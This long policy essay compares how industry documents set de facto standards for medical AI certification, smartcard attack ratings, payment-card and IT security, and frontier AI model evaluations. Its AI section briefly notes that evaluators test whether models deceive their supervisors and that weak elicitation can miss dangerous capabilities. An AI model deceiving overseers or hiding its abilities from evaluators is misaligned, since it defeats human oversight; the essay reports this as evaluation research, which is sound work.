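The best evidence of how the checklist works in practice comes from *AI meets Medtech*, a guide for small companies that Bayern Innovativ published in November 2024 with funding from the Bavarian government. The checklist is voluntary, but the guide tells companies that auditors ask these questions "in this or similar form" whenever the product file describes an AI component, and that the file must contain documented answers to all the relevant ones.

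According to the guide, a company cannot safely leave the questions until the audit, because preparing the data collection alone can take 10 to 20 months. If an auditor asks how the company checked the competence of the people who labelled its images, a company without records may have to start again. It is much cheaper to design the project around the questionnaire from the first day. Once most companies do so, the questionnaire describes what is generally accepted in the field, which moves it towards being the state of the art as ISO 14971 defines it.

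This evidence has limits. The guide comes from business promotion agencies, and a TÜV SÜD employee was among the experts who contributed. It describes audits in Germany, where the questionnaire had been in use for four years. It relies on version 5.1, which the joint version had replaced two weeks earlier. Notified bodies in other countries may apply the common text less thoroughly, and two auditors can accept different answers to the same question.

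### Devices that keep learning

The most consequential lines of the questionnaire, in its introduction, concern devices that keep learning in use. The reasoning starts from the rule that a manufacturer must validate software before selling it and the notified body must check the validation. If the device then learns from new data, its performance generally changes. A change that exceeds "a threshold" may count as significant and require a new conformity assessment before the changed device goes on the market. These assessments could not keep pace with a device that changes itself every week.

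Notified bodies therefore do not currently regard devices that update their models through "in-field self-learning mechanisms" as certifiable, unless the manufacturer takes measures that keep the device operating safely within the limits of its original validation. In October 2023, Taylor Wessing summarised the German bodies' position without this exception, saying that dynamic AI is in principle not certifiable. The bodies may have softened their position a little since then, or the summary may have left the exception out.

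No law contains this prohibition. In 2019 Johner, Molnar and their co-authors treated continuous learning as an option for manufacturers on certain conditions. The manufacturer had to show with figures why the balance of benefit and risk was better than for a device that doesn't learn, consider a way of resetting the system to a known state, and specify whether the learning would happen centrally or separately in each hospital. The 2024 questionnaire contains none of these conditions, so a manufacturer that wants to use the exception has to work out with its assessor how to qualify.

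The assessors have good reason to be cautious. Suppose a program that finds tumours on scans retrains itself every night on the diagnoses of one hospital's radiologists. If the radiologists have come to rely on the program, they will overlook some of the tumours it misses. Retraining then teaches the program to classify those scans as healthy, and it misses more tumours of the same kind. Nobody has examined the version now running, and the hospital's records will not show the problem, because they contain the same errors.

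But a frozen model can perform worse over time, because it stays as it was on the day of approval while hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change. The questionnaire asks manufacturers to watch for this drift after sale. They can then retrain the model and release a new version themselves, but they have to go back to a notified body if the change is significant. A company may put off an improvement because of the cost and the wait, which leaves patients with the older model for longer.

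The FDA looked for a way around this problem. Under its early proposal, which the Johner Institute describes, a manufacturer submits two documents with its first application. One lists the changes it expects to make, and the other, called an algorithm change protocol, explains how it will make and test them. The Institute gives the example of software that warns of a patient's deterioration. If the FDA has approved the manufacturer's plan to reduce false alarms, the manufacturer can release the improved version without a new approval. If it discovers that the software can also give the warning 15 minutes in advance, and wants to advertise this, it needs a new approval because the device now has a wider purpose. The US Congress wrote the approach into law in December 2022 as the "predetermined change control plan".

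The American method limits what a device can learn, because the regulator examines each type of change in advance. The regulator then has to trust the manufacturer's tests of the actual change. In Europe, the assessor examines the changed device itself, at least if the change is significant. The European method is safer if manufacturers tend to test their own updates carelessly, but the American one is better for patients if the main problem is that useful updates arrive late.

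The two systems may be growing closer. According to slides from BVMed, the German medical technology association, Article 43(4) of the AI Act does not treat changes to a learning system as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment. The slides say the Medical Device Coordination Group reads the Medical Device Regulation the same way. If so, the law gives manufacturers a clearer route for such changes than the notified bodies' own questionnaire does.

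The boundary between a small change and a significant one remains vague. The treatment of learning devices depends on the terms "significant change" and "substantial modification", and Team-NB's position paper on the AI Act, *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), asked the legislator to define both clearly. Notified bodies have nonetheless taken a firm position on self-learning devices.

### Waiting for the next version

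When Team-NB and IG-NB adopted the joint text, they said that they had not considered the specific requirements of the AI Act and that a "comprehensive revision" would follow. In June 2026, Team-NB was still offering version 1 on its website, with the same announcement. A year earlier, regulators in the Medical Device Coordination Group and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, had already issued MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers on how the AI Act fits with medical device law.

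The notified bodies have some reason to wait before revising the questionnaire. Nobody can say exactly what it should include until the Commission decides which of the AI Act's requirements to limit for medical devices. Team-NB has also argued that assessors and manufacturers already have substantial expertise, and that the remaining difficulties will be mainly administrative and legal.

That is probably right for much of the list, since the Act and the questionnaire overlap considerably on data, risk management and documentation. It is less convincing for the items the assessors weakened after 2019. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's instructions for use to state its accuracy, but the notified bodies' question about quality criteria in the instructions still begins with "If useful".

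## How did laboratories and industry groups set the bar in cybersecurity?

Unlike the notified bodies' questionnaire for medical AI, which has about 190 questions, the tests for smartcards, the secure chips in bank cards, passports and SIM cards, have a pass mark. Laboratories score each successful attack by its difficulty, and a card earns the highest rating only if the easiest attack they find scores at least 31 points. Chip makers, laboratories and certification authorities worked out this scale among themselves, and EU law now requires assessors to use it.

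Two other cybersecurity benchmarks began outside the formal standards system. The big card companies set up a body to write PCI DSS, the security standard for payment card data, and they impose it by contract. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, publishes a voluntary guideline on the state of the art that auditors use. All three benchmarks are older than the medical questionnaire, so they show how such a text can change over time.

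### What the formal standard left open

Smartcard makers have had a formal standard since the 1990s, the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. A manufacturer states its security claims for a product, an approved laboratory tests them, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate. In *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (2012), Boswell, technical manager at the British testing laboratory SiVenture, counted over 500 certificates for smartcards, far more than for any other type of product.

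The framework is deliberately general because it has to suit many kinds of product. It comes with a warning that misuse of this flexibility "may result in meaningless evaluation results". It does not specify which attacks a laboratory should try on a chip, or how to judge an attack that only partly succeeds. Boswell counted these decisions among the most important work in smartcard evaluation.

The smartcard industry made the rules for rating attacks in the International Security Certification Initiative. Merle, who worked at a French testing laboratory, calls it an "informal group of the major actors of the smartcard industry" in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, and lists hardware and card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. The experts who rate attacks now meet as the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup, or JHAS. JIL is the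 Joint Interpretation Library, where European certification authorities publish their shared interpretation of the Common Criteria. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, the group is "industry-led". Eurosmart, the industry's trade association, runs it, and its director comes from the chip maker STMicroelectronics.

Eurosmart also mentions "end users" among the members. These are probably banks and other organisations that issue cards, since Merle's list has service providers but no consumer group.

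Outsiders can read the rating scale, but most cannot see how the group has applied it to particular attacks. A full description of a working attack would help criminals, so the group's public paper only outlines the types of attack and refers readers to the certification bodies for details and sample ratings. The same secrecy is spreading to software, where an expert group at the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) rates attacks by the JHAS method, for members only and under a non-disclosure agreement.

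Foreign competitors also felt shut out. AIST's *組込システムに対するセキュリティ評価技術の研究開発* (2010), a project description from a Japanese public research institute, calls the security evaluation of chips a European monopoly and the European criteria a major barrier for Japanese firms. Japan's government backed a Japanese group with a liaison to JHAS. The country's certification body also sent staff to train at European laboratories, according to IPA's *JISEC-Evaluation and Certification*.

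New laboratories face a high barrier even inside Europe. The certification authorities found general accreditation too vague to guarantee credible results, so they wrote the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart cards and similar devices* (2020). A laboratory must own most of the tools it needs for test attacks, and its staff must be able to adapt known attacks and, in principle, develop new ones. These requirements probably improve the testing, but they also limit how many people can take part.

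### How an attack gets its points

The current public version of the scale is version 2 of *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Evaluators rate two phases of an attack separately. In the identification phase, someone works out the attack and shows that it succeeds. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker repeats it on another card by following the first attacker's instructions. The separation matters because an attack that takes months to develop may take only an afternoon to repeat.

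Each phase gets points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to sample cards, and equipment. A sixth factor, special test cards that the manufacturer provides to speed up the work, adds no points if the laboratory doesn't use them. The attack below is invented, but the point values are official.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month | 5 | Under a week | 4 |
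| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Sensitive: only certain teams at the manufacturer have it | 4 | Nothing beyond the instructions | 0 |
| Access | 10 to 29 cards | 1 | Fewer than 10 cards | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 18 | | 10 |

The attack scores 28 points. A total of 25 to 30 means that the card resists attackers with "moderate" potential, and 31 or more means "high". If this is the easiest successful attack, the card qualifies for "moderate", one level below the top.

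If the laboratory classifies the main instrument as "bespoke" rather than "specialised", each phase gains two points, the total rises to 32, and the card passes at the top level. The classification depends mainly on the purchase price, with the line at €200,000, so an instrument at €190,000 and one at €210,000 could lead to different certificates for the same chip. Evaluators may depart from the price rule case by case because, according to the paper, the categories have no clear border.

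Laboratories also use judgment when they estimate how long a real attacker would need, and they rarely spend more than three months attacking a product themselves. For a new chip, the guidance suggests about three person-months of testing, and an evaluator who deviates from this has to explain why. The manufacturer, which gains from a high score, may challenge the rating before certification. If the manufacturer, the laboratory and the certification body can't agree, the certification body decides.

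The scale breaks the vague question of whether a card is secure into about ten smaller ones, each with a definition and a number. Boswell named repeatability as the main challenge, and two experts can still answer the smaller questions differently, but they can at least see which ones they disagree on.

### Revising the scale

Merle's undated slides show an older version of the table, in which the threshold for "high" was already 31, but the points awarded for some attacks have since changed. An attack that takes more than four months in each phase can now earn 16 points for time instead of 13, although the laboratory must justify the extra points with measurements. An attack that needs 20 cards in each phase now earns three points for them instead of six. These changes make some cards easier to certify and others harder.

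New kinds of attack are slow to become certification requirements. According to Boswell, researchers first demonstrate an attack in ideal conditions, then refine it and look for countermeasures. The attack is mature enough to become a rated example and a clear requirement for certification only after laboratories and manufacturers have built equipment for it. Until laboratories adopt an attack, the Common Criteria community can do little more than follow the research.

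Boswell listed seven kinds of attack that changed what evaluators and developers expected of a card, so the tests got harder. The international managers of the Common Criteria took the smartcard group as a model for other technologies, even as they retreated to a low level of assurance for most products except smartcards and payment terminals. This is decent evidence that the group demanded more than the formal standard alone would have. It's weaker evidence that cards became safer against real attacks, because Boswell had no comparison with uncertified cards, and a manufacturer that pays for the hardest test may build good chips anyway.

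### When the law adopted the papers

In January 2024 the Commission gave the group's work official status through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The regulation sets up the EUCC, a European certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, which has applied since 27 February 2025. It creates a category of "state-of-the-art documents", which specify evaluation methods, tools or security requirements. An annex lists these documents, including the paper on attack ratings.

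These documents bind assessors more tightly than a harmonised standard, such as the one for lifts that Orona was free to depart from. Under the EUCC, laboratories must apply the relevant state-of-the-art documents as a minimum. An assessor who wants to leave one out has to justify this to the national cybersecurity authority and may not issue a certificate until the authority decides. Nor may a manufacturer assess its own product. (It can usually choose whether to seek a certificate at all, unless another law or a customer requires one.)

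The EUCC uses the term "state of the art" differently from most product law, where a document is only evidence of it. Under the EUCC, officials decide which document counts as the state of the art, and it keeps that status until they replace it.

Replacing such a document takes a long time, as version 2 of the rating paper shows. JHAS's text, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), dates from February 2024. ENISA's version followed a year later, and the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which represents the member states' authorities, endorsed it on 11 March 2025. The Commission notified trading partners of its draft law in August, and they could comment on the *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025) until 3 October. The Commission adopted *Commission Implementing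 Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) on 8 December. Certifications already under way could continue with the older version.

The process took 22 months, and the document history describes the changes as a clarification about access to confidential information and a reference to another paper. A substantial revision is unlikely to be faster. The delay does limited damage because the paper states that its list of attacks is incomplete and encourages laboratories to look for new ones. But prices and points can go out of date while the annex stays the same.

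Responding to an earlier proposal to amend the EUCC, Eurosmart called the updating process "cumbersome". It wanted at least the list of recommended security profiles to move to a web portal that ENISA or the Commission could update directly. That would be quicker, but it would also remove a stage at which governments and outsiders can object, and Eurosmart runs the group that writes the rating paper. Some delay is probably worth accepting for a text with the force of law, though 22 months for a clarification is hard to defend.

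### Card companies write the rules for shops

American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006. They own and govern it in equal shares, according to the council's *About us*. Its best-known standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), applies to any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its requirements cover areas including encryption, access to systems and regular testing.

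Contracts, rather than a law covering all these businesses, make the standard compulsory. Each card company includes PCI DSS in its own compliance programme, and its contracts with banks pass the duty on to shops. The restaurant trade site Fast Casual reminded its readers that the individual card companies, not the Council, enforce compliance and set the penalties. A shop that refuses the terms can't take cards. For most shops this threat is more immediate than a fine from a regulator, so a private standard can have as much practical force as a law.

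The contracts also determine who may assess compliance. The founding companies recognise the assessors whom the Council has qualified, so the same organisation writes the standard and approves the people who check compliance with it. In the smartcard scheme, public authorities oversee certification, so the groups that write the requirements do not control it.

Shops can comment on the standard but have little control over it. Businesses can join the PCI Security Standards Council as Participating Organizations, review drafts and elect a Board of Advisors. According to the Council, the board gives input, while an Executive Committee of founding and "strategic" members sets policy. The Council's *Standards Development Policy* (2025) refers to a formal procedure for requesting comments. A small shop that never joins has to follow rules it had no part in writing, and cardholders have no representatives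 of their own.

This arrangement creates a different bias from the one in smartcards. Chip makers help write a test that their own products must pass, so they may make it too easy. Card companies write rules that mostly bind others, and they lose money and reputation when criminals steal card data. They therefore have good reason to ask for strong security and less reason to care what it costs a restaurant.

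Evidence that PCI DSS has reduced theft is weak, partly because large firms with good security staff are more likely to comply, and they might suffer fewer thefts even without the standard. An assessment also covers a company only at the time it is done. If thieves break in six months later, investigators will usually find some requirement that the company wasn't meeting on the day of the theft. If thefts are always blamed on such lapses, none can count as evidence against the standard. A fair test would compare similar shops before and after they had to comply, using theft data that the card companies and banks hold.

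### TeleTrusT and the undefined term

Germany's IT security law required operators of critical infrastructure to respect the state of the art but did not specify which technical measures this meant. TeleTrusT set up a task force in 2015 to work that out, according to TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"*. A lawyer, Karsten Bartels, and an IT consultant, Tomasz Lawicki, lead the task force. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later required everyone who handles personal data to take the state of the art into account, also without specifying the measures.

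The task force uses a standard form to score each measure, such as a way of encrypting email or detecting intruders. Experts rate how far specialists recognise the measure and how well proven it is in practice. The two scores place the measure at one of the three levels from the *Kalkar* judgment. A research result with few users scores low on both, a generally accepted rule scores high on both, and the state of the art lies in between.

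A very high score is therefore not the goal, since a company that relies on an ageing measure could fall short of the law. The method also records the reasons for a classification, which partly addresses Schmitz's complaint that outsiders may not learn an association's criteria. But the scores are still the opinions of TeleTrusT's experts about a type of measure in general, and a company can install a good measure badly. A smartcard laboratory, by contrast, has to attack the actual product before it awards points.

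The opinions come mainly from people who sell security. The guideline's 2023 English edition lists contributors from vendors such as CrowdStrike, Genua and Hornetsecurity, as well as consultancies and a law firm (Bartels, Barth and colleagues, 2023). Vendors see many attacks and know which products work. They also gain customers when the guideline counts their kind of product as state of the art, because companies then have a legal reason to buy it. The businesses that have to pay for the measures, and the people whose data the measures protect, are much less visible among the contributors.

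The task force opens its recommendations to public discussion as part of regular updates, according to TeleTrusT's *State of the art*. No authority has to approve a new edition. TeleTrusT published a revised German text in June 2025 and had English and Dutch versions by October, as Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) reported.

TeleTrusT calls the guideline a starting point that cannot replace an assessment of the individual case, but in practice it carries more weight. *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes it as a widely recognised industry standard that often comes up in audits, procurement and supervision. This shows that the guideline has filled the gap in the law, as the medical questionnaire did, but not that companies following it suffer fewer attacks. The briefing is weak evidence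 even of how often auditors use the guideline, because it comes from a firm that advises on compliance.

### The Cyber Resilience Act repeats the problem

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends security duties to almost every product with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including secure design, begin on 11 December 2027.

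The first two standards are EN 40000-1-1, which defines the vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2, which covers principles, risk management and the product's life cycle. Both passed the formal vote at CEN and CENELEC on 1 October 2026 and entered the publishing stage in November, according to *Where the CRA stands today*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The Commission must still cite them before they confer a presumption of conformity. As with AI, the process standard came before the standards that would specify how good a product must be.

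The European Commission asked for 26 standards on particular types of product under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) by 30 October 2026, as CRA Guide reports, and the standards bodies are writing them as 31 separate texts. In July the Commission drafted a two-month extension, described in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), but never formally adopted it. In November the product standards were still outstanding. The general standards on product security are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the CRA's duties begin. Even if the committees meet that deadline, few manufacturers could redesign a product in six weeks.

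For most products, the manufacturer judges its own compliance. Some "important" products, such as password managers and routers, need an outside assessment if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards or an accepted alternative. The delay in harmonised standards therefore sends more work to notified bodies, as it does for biometric systems under the AI Act.

Until the remaining standards arrive, assessors and manufacturers have to combine several sources. The Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), Jones Day expects notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently. Manufacturers can also compare their current practices under existing standards with the Act's requirements and document how they close the gaps.

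Many manufacturers will work from draft standards. Applus+ Laboratories' *CRA requirements standards mapping* tracks the relevant texts and their status so that manufacturers can prepare without waiting for the final versions. Preparing early is sensible, but it gives laboratories early influence over how their customers read an unfinished text. By the time a standard is final, a laboratory may have tested dozens of products against its own reading of the draft.

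Smartcard makers face the smallest gap, because the new drafts build on the benchmark they already use. iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) lists a draft for chips that must withstand attackers with moderate or high attack potential, as defined in the Common Criteria. In a companion draft on card applications, iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for smartcards or similar devices, including secure elements*, products are expected to be evaluated under the EUCC.

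There may also be a quicker route. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* lists a further legal act on the presumption of conformity, planned for the last quarter of 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission attach that presumption to certificates from European schemes, so the new act will probably cover the EUCC. If it does, a points table that began in an informal industry group would help determine whether a chip may carry the CE marking.

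## Who decides what counts as an adequate test of a frontier AI model?

Each developer of frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, chooses which dangers to test for, how much effort to put into the tests, and what result would make it hold a model back. Evaluators of these models have no equivalent of the table a smartcard laboratory uses to look up how many points an attack is worth and how many a card needs to pass. Outside evaluators, government institutes and an industry body influence the developers' choices. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have begun to refer to the resulting practice in law.

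### Developers' safety frameworks

The main written source of testing norms is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then applies. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published its first framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks under such a policy. Four more joined later, and METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as archived in December 2025, lists six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

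In each framework, the developer names a dangerous capability in advance, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it. METR found in 2024 that the first three frameworks all covered help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour. All three developers planned tests during training and before and after deployment, and meant the tests to bring out everything the model could do.

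The frameworks agree less on quantities. A developer might promise in its framework to apply safeguards if a model gives "significant" help to a person with basic technical training. The developer then decides how much help is significant and which experiment would measure it.

A developer can also rewrite its own framework at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. EU officials, by comparison, needed 22 months to bring one clarification of the smartcard rating paper into law. Fast revision suits a technology that changes every few months, but outsiders must check which version applies before they can tell what a company has promised.

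METR plays an unusually large part in this. It proposed the concept, compares the published frameworks, offers developers its support, and tests their models. It has also drafted two example frameworks for others to adapt, which it describes as illustrations, not recommendations. The 2019 guideline on medical AI, written by seven people, had a similar influence on the notified bodies' questionnaire. In both cases, a small group that started early wrote the text that others found easiest to build on.

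### What the tests consist of

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the methods in more detail. It was published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The methods include "threat simulations", in which people simulate a large part of a harmful scenario. For biological weapons, novices might attempt a core sequence of steps, some with access to the model and some without. The evaluators then measure how much the model raises the success rate.

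In a hypothetical trial, 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 16 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 32%, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of almost 30 percentage points. The developer could accurately report either that it found no statistically significant effect or that it could not rule out a large one. If a framework doesn't settle in advance how to treat an inconclusive result, the company that wants to release the model makes that choice.

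This problem is hard to avoid because the tests usually have to support the conclusion that a model can't do something dangerous. Success at a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, but failure may only mean that the evaluators used poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Evaluators call getting the best performance out of a model "elicitation". In 2024 a commenter in the forum thread *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* said of the UK government's tests of that model that an evaluator with shallow access could easily miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time and better techniques, would later find.

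Written benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The practical ceiling is about 93% because roughly one question in fifteen contains an error. Companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results. Once every new model scores near the ceiling, the test can't show which of them is more dangerous.

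This is a serious problem for safety frameworks. The forum essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that developers justify releases partly by pointing to an upper limit on the risk. A hard test can support such a limit only if the model fails it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had already argued that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that governance plans gave them.

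### Outside evaluators and government institutes

Outside organisations do some of the testing. METR concentrates on what models can do without human help, and Apollo Research, a British organisation, on whether they deceive the people who supervise them. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, METR and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, both tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release. The terms on which these organisations get access and may publish vary by agreement.

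The evaluators also develop methods with the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a way to measure why some traits spread during training, has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chip makers and laboratories worked together similarly on smartcards, but authorities had to approve the laboratories. AI evaluators owe their position mainly to their reputation and to developers' willingness to give them access.

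Britain set up a government institute to test frontier AI models in late 2023, now called the AI Security Institute. The United States created a similar one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within its standards agency. Both began by testing models under voluntary agreements and had no power to block a release. They coordinate with other countries' institutes through an international network. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (interface, 2025) lists this network among the foundations of current AI governance.

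The British institute may have had its widest influence through software. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, which METR and many others have adopted. Evaluators who share a program can more easily repeat one another's tests. They also tend to keep its default settings, so some testing choices spread without anyone having argued for them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

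The best-known measure from this community is the task-completion time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that ranged from a few seconds of work to more than eight hours. It paid skilled people to do many of the tasks and recorded how long they took. It then had each model attempt the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results:

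*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half.

A hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would succeed 77% of the time on a task that takes a person 15 minutes, and 23% of the time on a four-hour task. A user who wants a success rate of 80% would have to stay with tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of the model's horizon. METR found a gap of about that size for real models.

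METR found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best, had a horizon of nearly an hour. Forecasters and journalists quickly picked up the trend, and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, built on it within weeks. Part of the appeal is surely that anyone can understand an hour of work, whereas 86.4% on MMLU means little to most people. The scale also has no ceiling in principle.

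METR has been fairly strict about the number's limits. The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, not how long a model can work alone. It also doesn't mean that the model can do an hour of any job. The test tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and they seldom involve other people or changing circumstances. Horizons can be much longer or shorter in other fields. The human times also depend on who does the work. On a set of problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

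METR can also run out of hard enough tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the model completes nearly everything in the set, that length lies beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in the data move the estimate by many hours. According to *The benchmarks have blinked first*, on the news site tokenfeed, METR reported that its method could no longer reliably measure Claude Mythos Preview. Tokenfeed is a minor outlet, but the result is what one would expect from the method.

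The time horizon is still not a safety test. METR has never set a time horizon above which a model is too dangerous to release, and a long horizon on programming tasks is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The measure became a common reference because it was clear, repeatable and available.

### How the law takes up the practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No harmonised standard contains such protocols, so most of the detail comes from the *Safety and Security Chapter* of the voluntary Code of Practice (July 2025).

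The chapter defines its terms differently from product law. "Best practice" is what the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. "State of the art" goes beyond that, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. A method that most of the field uses is state of the art almost by definition under ISO 14971, the medical device standard, but a developer that copies its rivals' tests may have reached only best practice under the Code. The Code's wording is closest to the strictest of the three levels in the *Kalkar* judgment, the state of science and technology.

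Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". They may use something less advanced only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Their evaluations must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce, and the people running them must elicit the model's abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could. Independent outside evaluators must also take part unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

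This text is demanding, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it could shape expectations outside Europe as a minimum standard. It is weakest on who identifies the forefront. The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. So few providers could agree on best practice in a single meeting, and much of the research beyond best practice comes from the same companies or from evaluators who work with them. The Commission's AI Office can disagree with them. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

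Developers may also show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, relies on developers even more openly. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and uses outside assessors. The law doesn't prescribe a test or a threshold. But a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a voluntary promise becomes binding once published.

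New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's model, with effect from 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act drops this prohibition and relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. The prohibition would have given courts a standard that did not depend on what developers had written. It would also have left developers unsure what "unreasonable" meant, which is the usual complaint when formal standards are missing.

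Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that already looks doubtful. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed less than this. If the figure covers all the training that the laws count, including later fine-tuning, some of the most capable models fall outside the definition of a frontier model. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

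### Perplexity, a yardstick under negotiation

In November 2026, OpenAI began to argue publicly for a new common measure. Its chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by how well they predict text and use the result to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards.

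A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is, on average, by the token that actually comes next:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over *N* tokens)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Suppose a test passage has four tokens.

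| | Probabilities given to the correct tokens | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.04 | 2.83 |
| Model B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

Model B's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options, and Model A's are as uncertain as a choice among nearly three. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity, "loss".

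OpenAI published this figure for its own models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest ones. METR's Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

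Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At the recent rate, models would go from 0.80 to 0.70 in about eight months. EN 18286, the only finished standard for the AI Act, took longer than that to go from public enquiry to citation. An ordinary standards committee could therefore hardly agree on a first limit before developers reached it. This is a fair argument for letting developers start by agreeing on one among themselves.

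The measure is attractive because developers already calculate it and it doesn't saturate as MMLU did. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for limits (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). By contrast, a limit on computing power misses improvements in efficiency, as the figures for Claude suggest.

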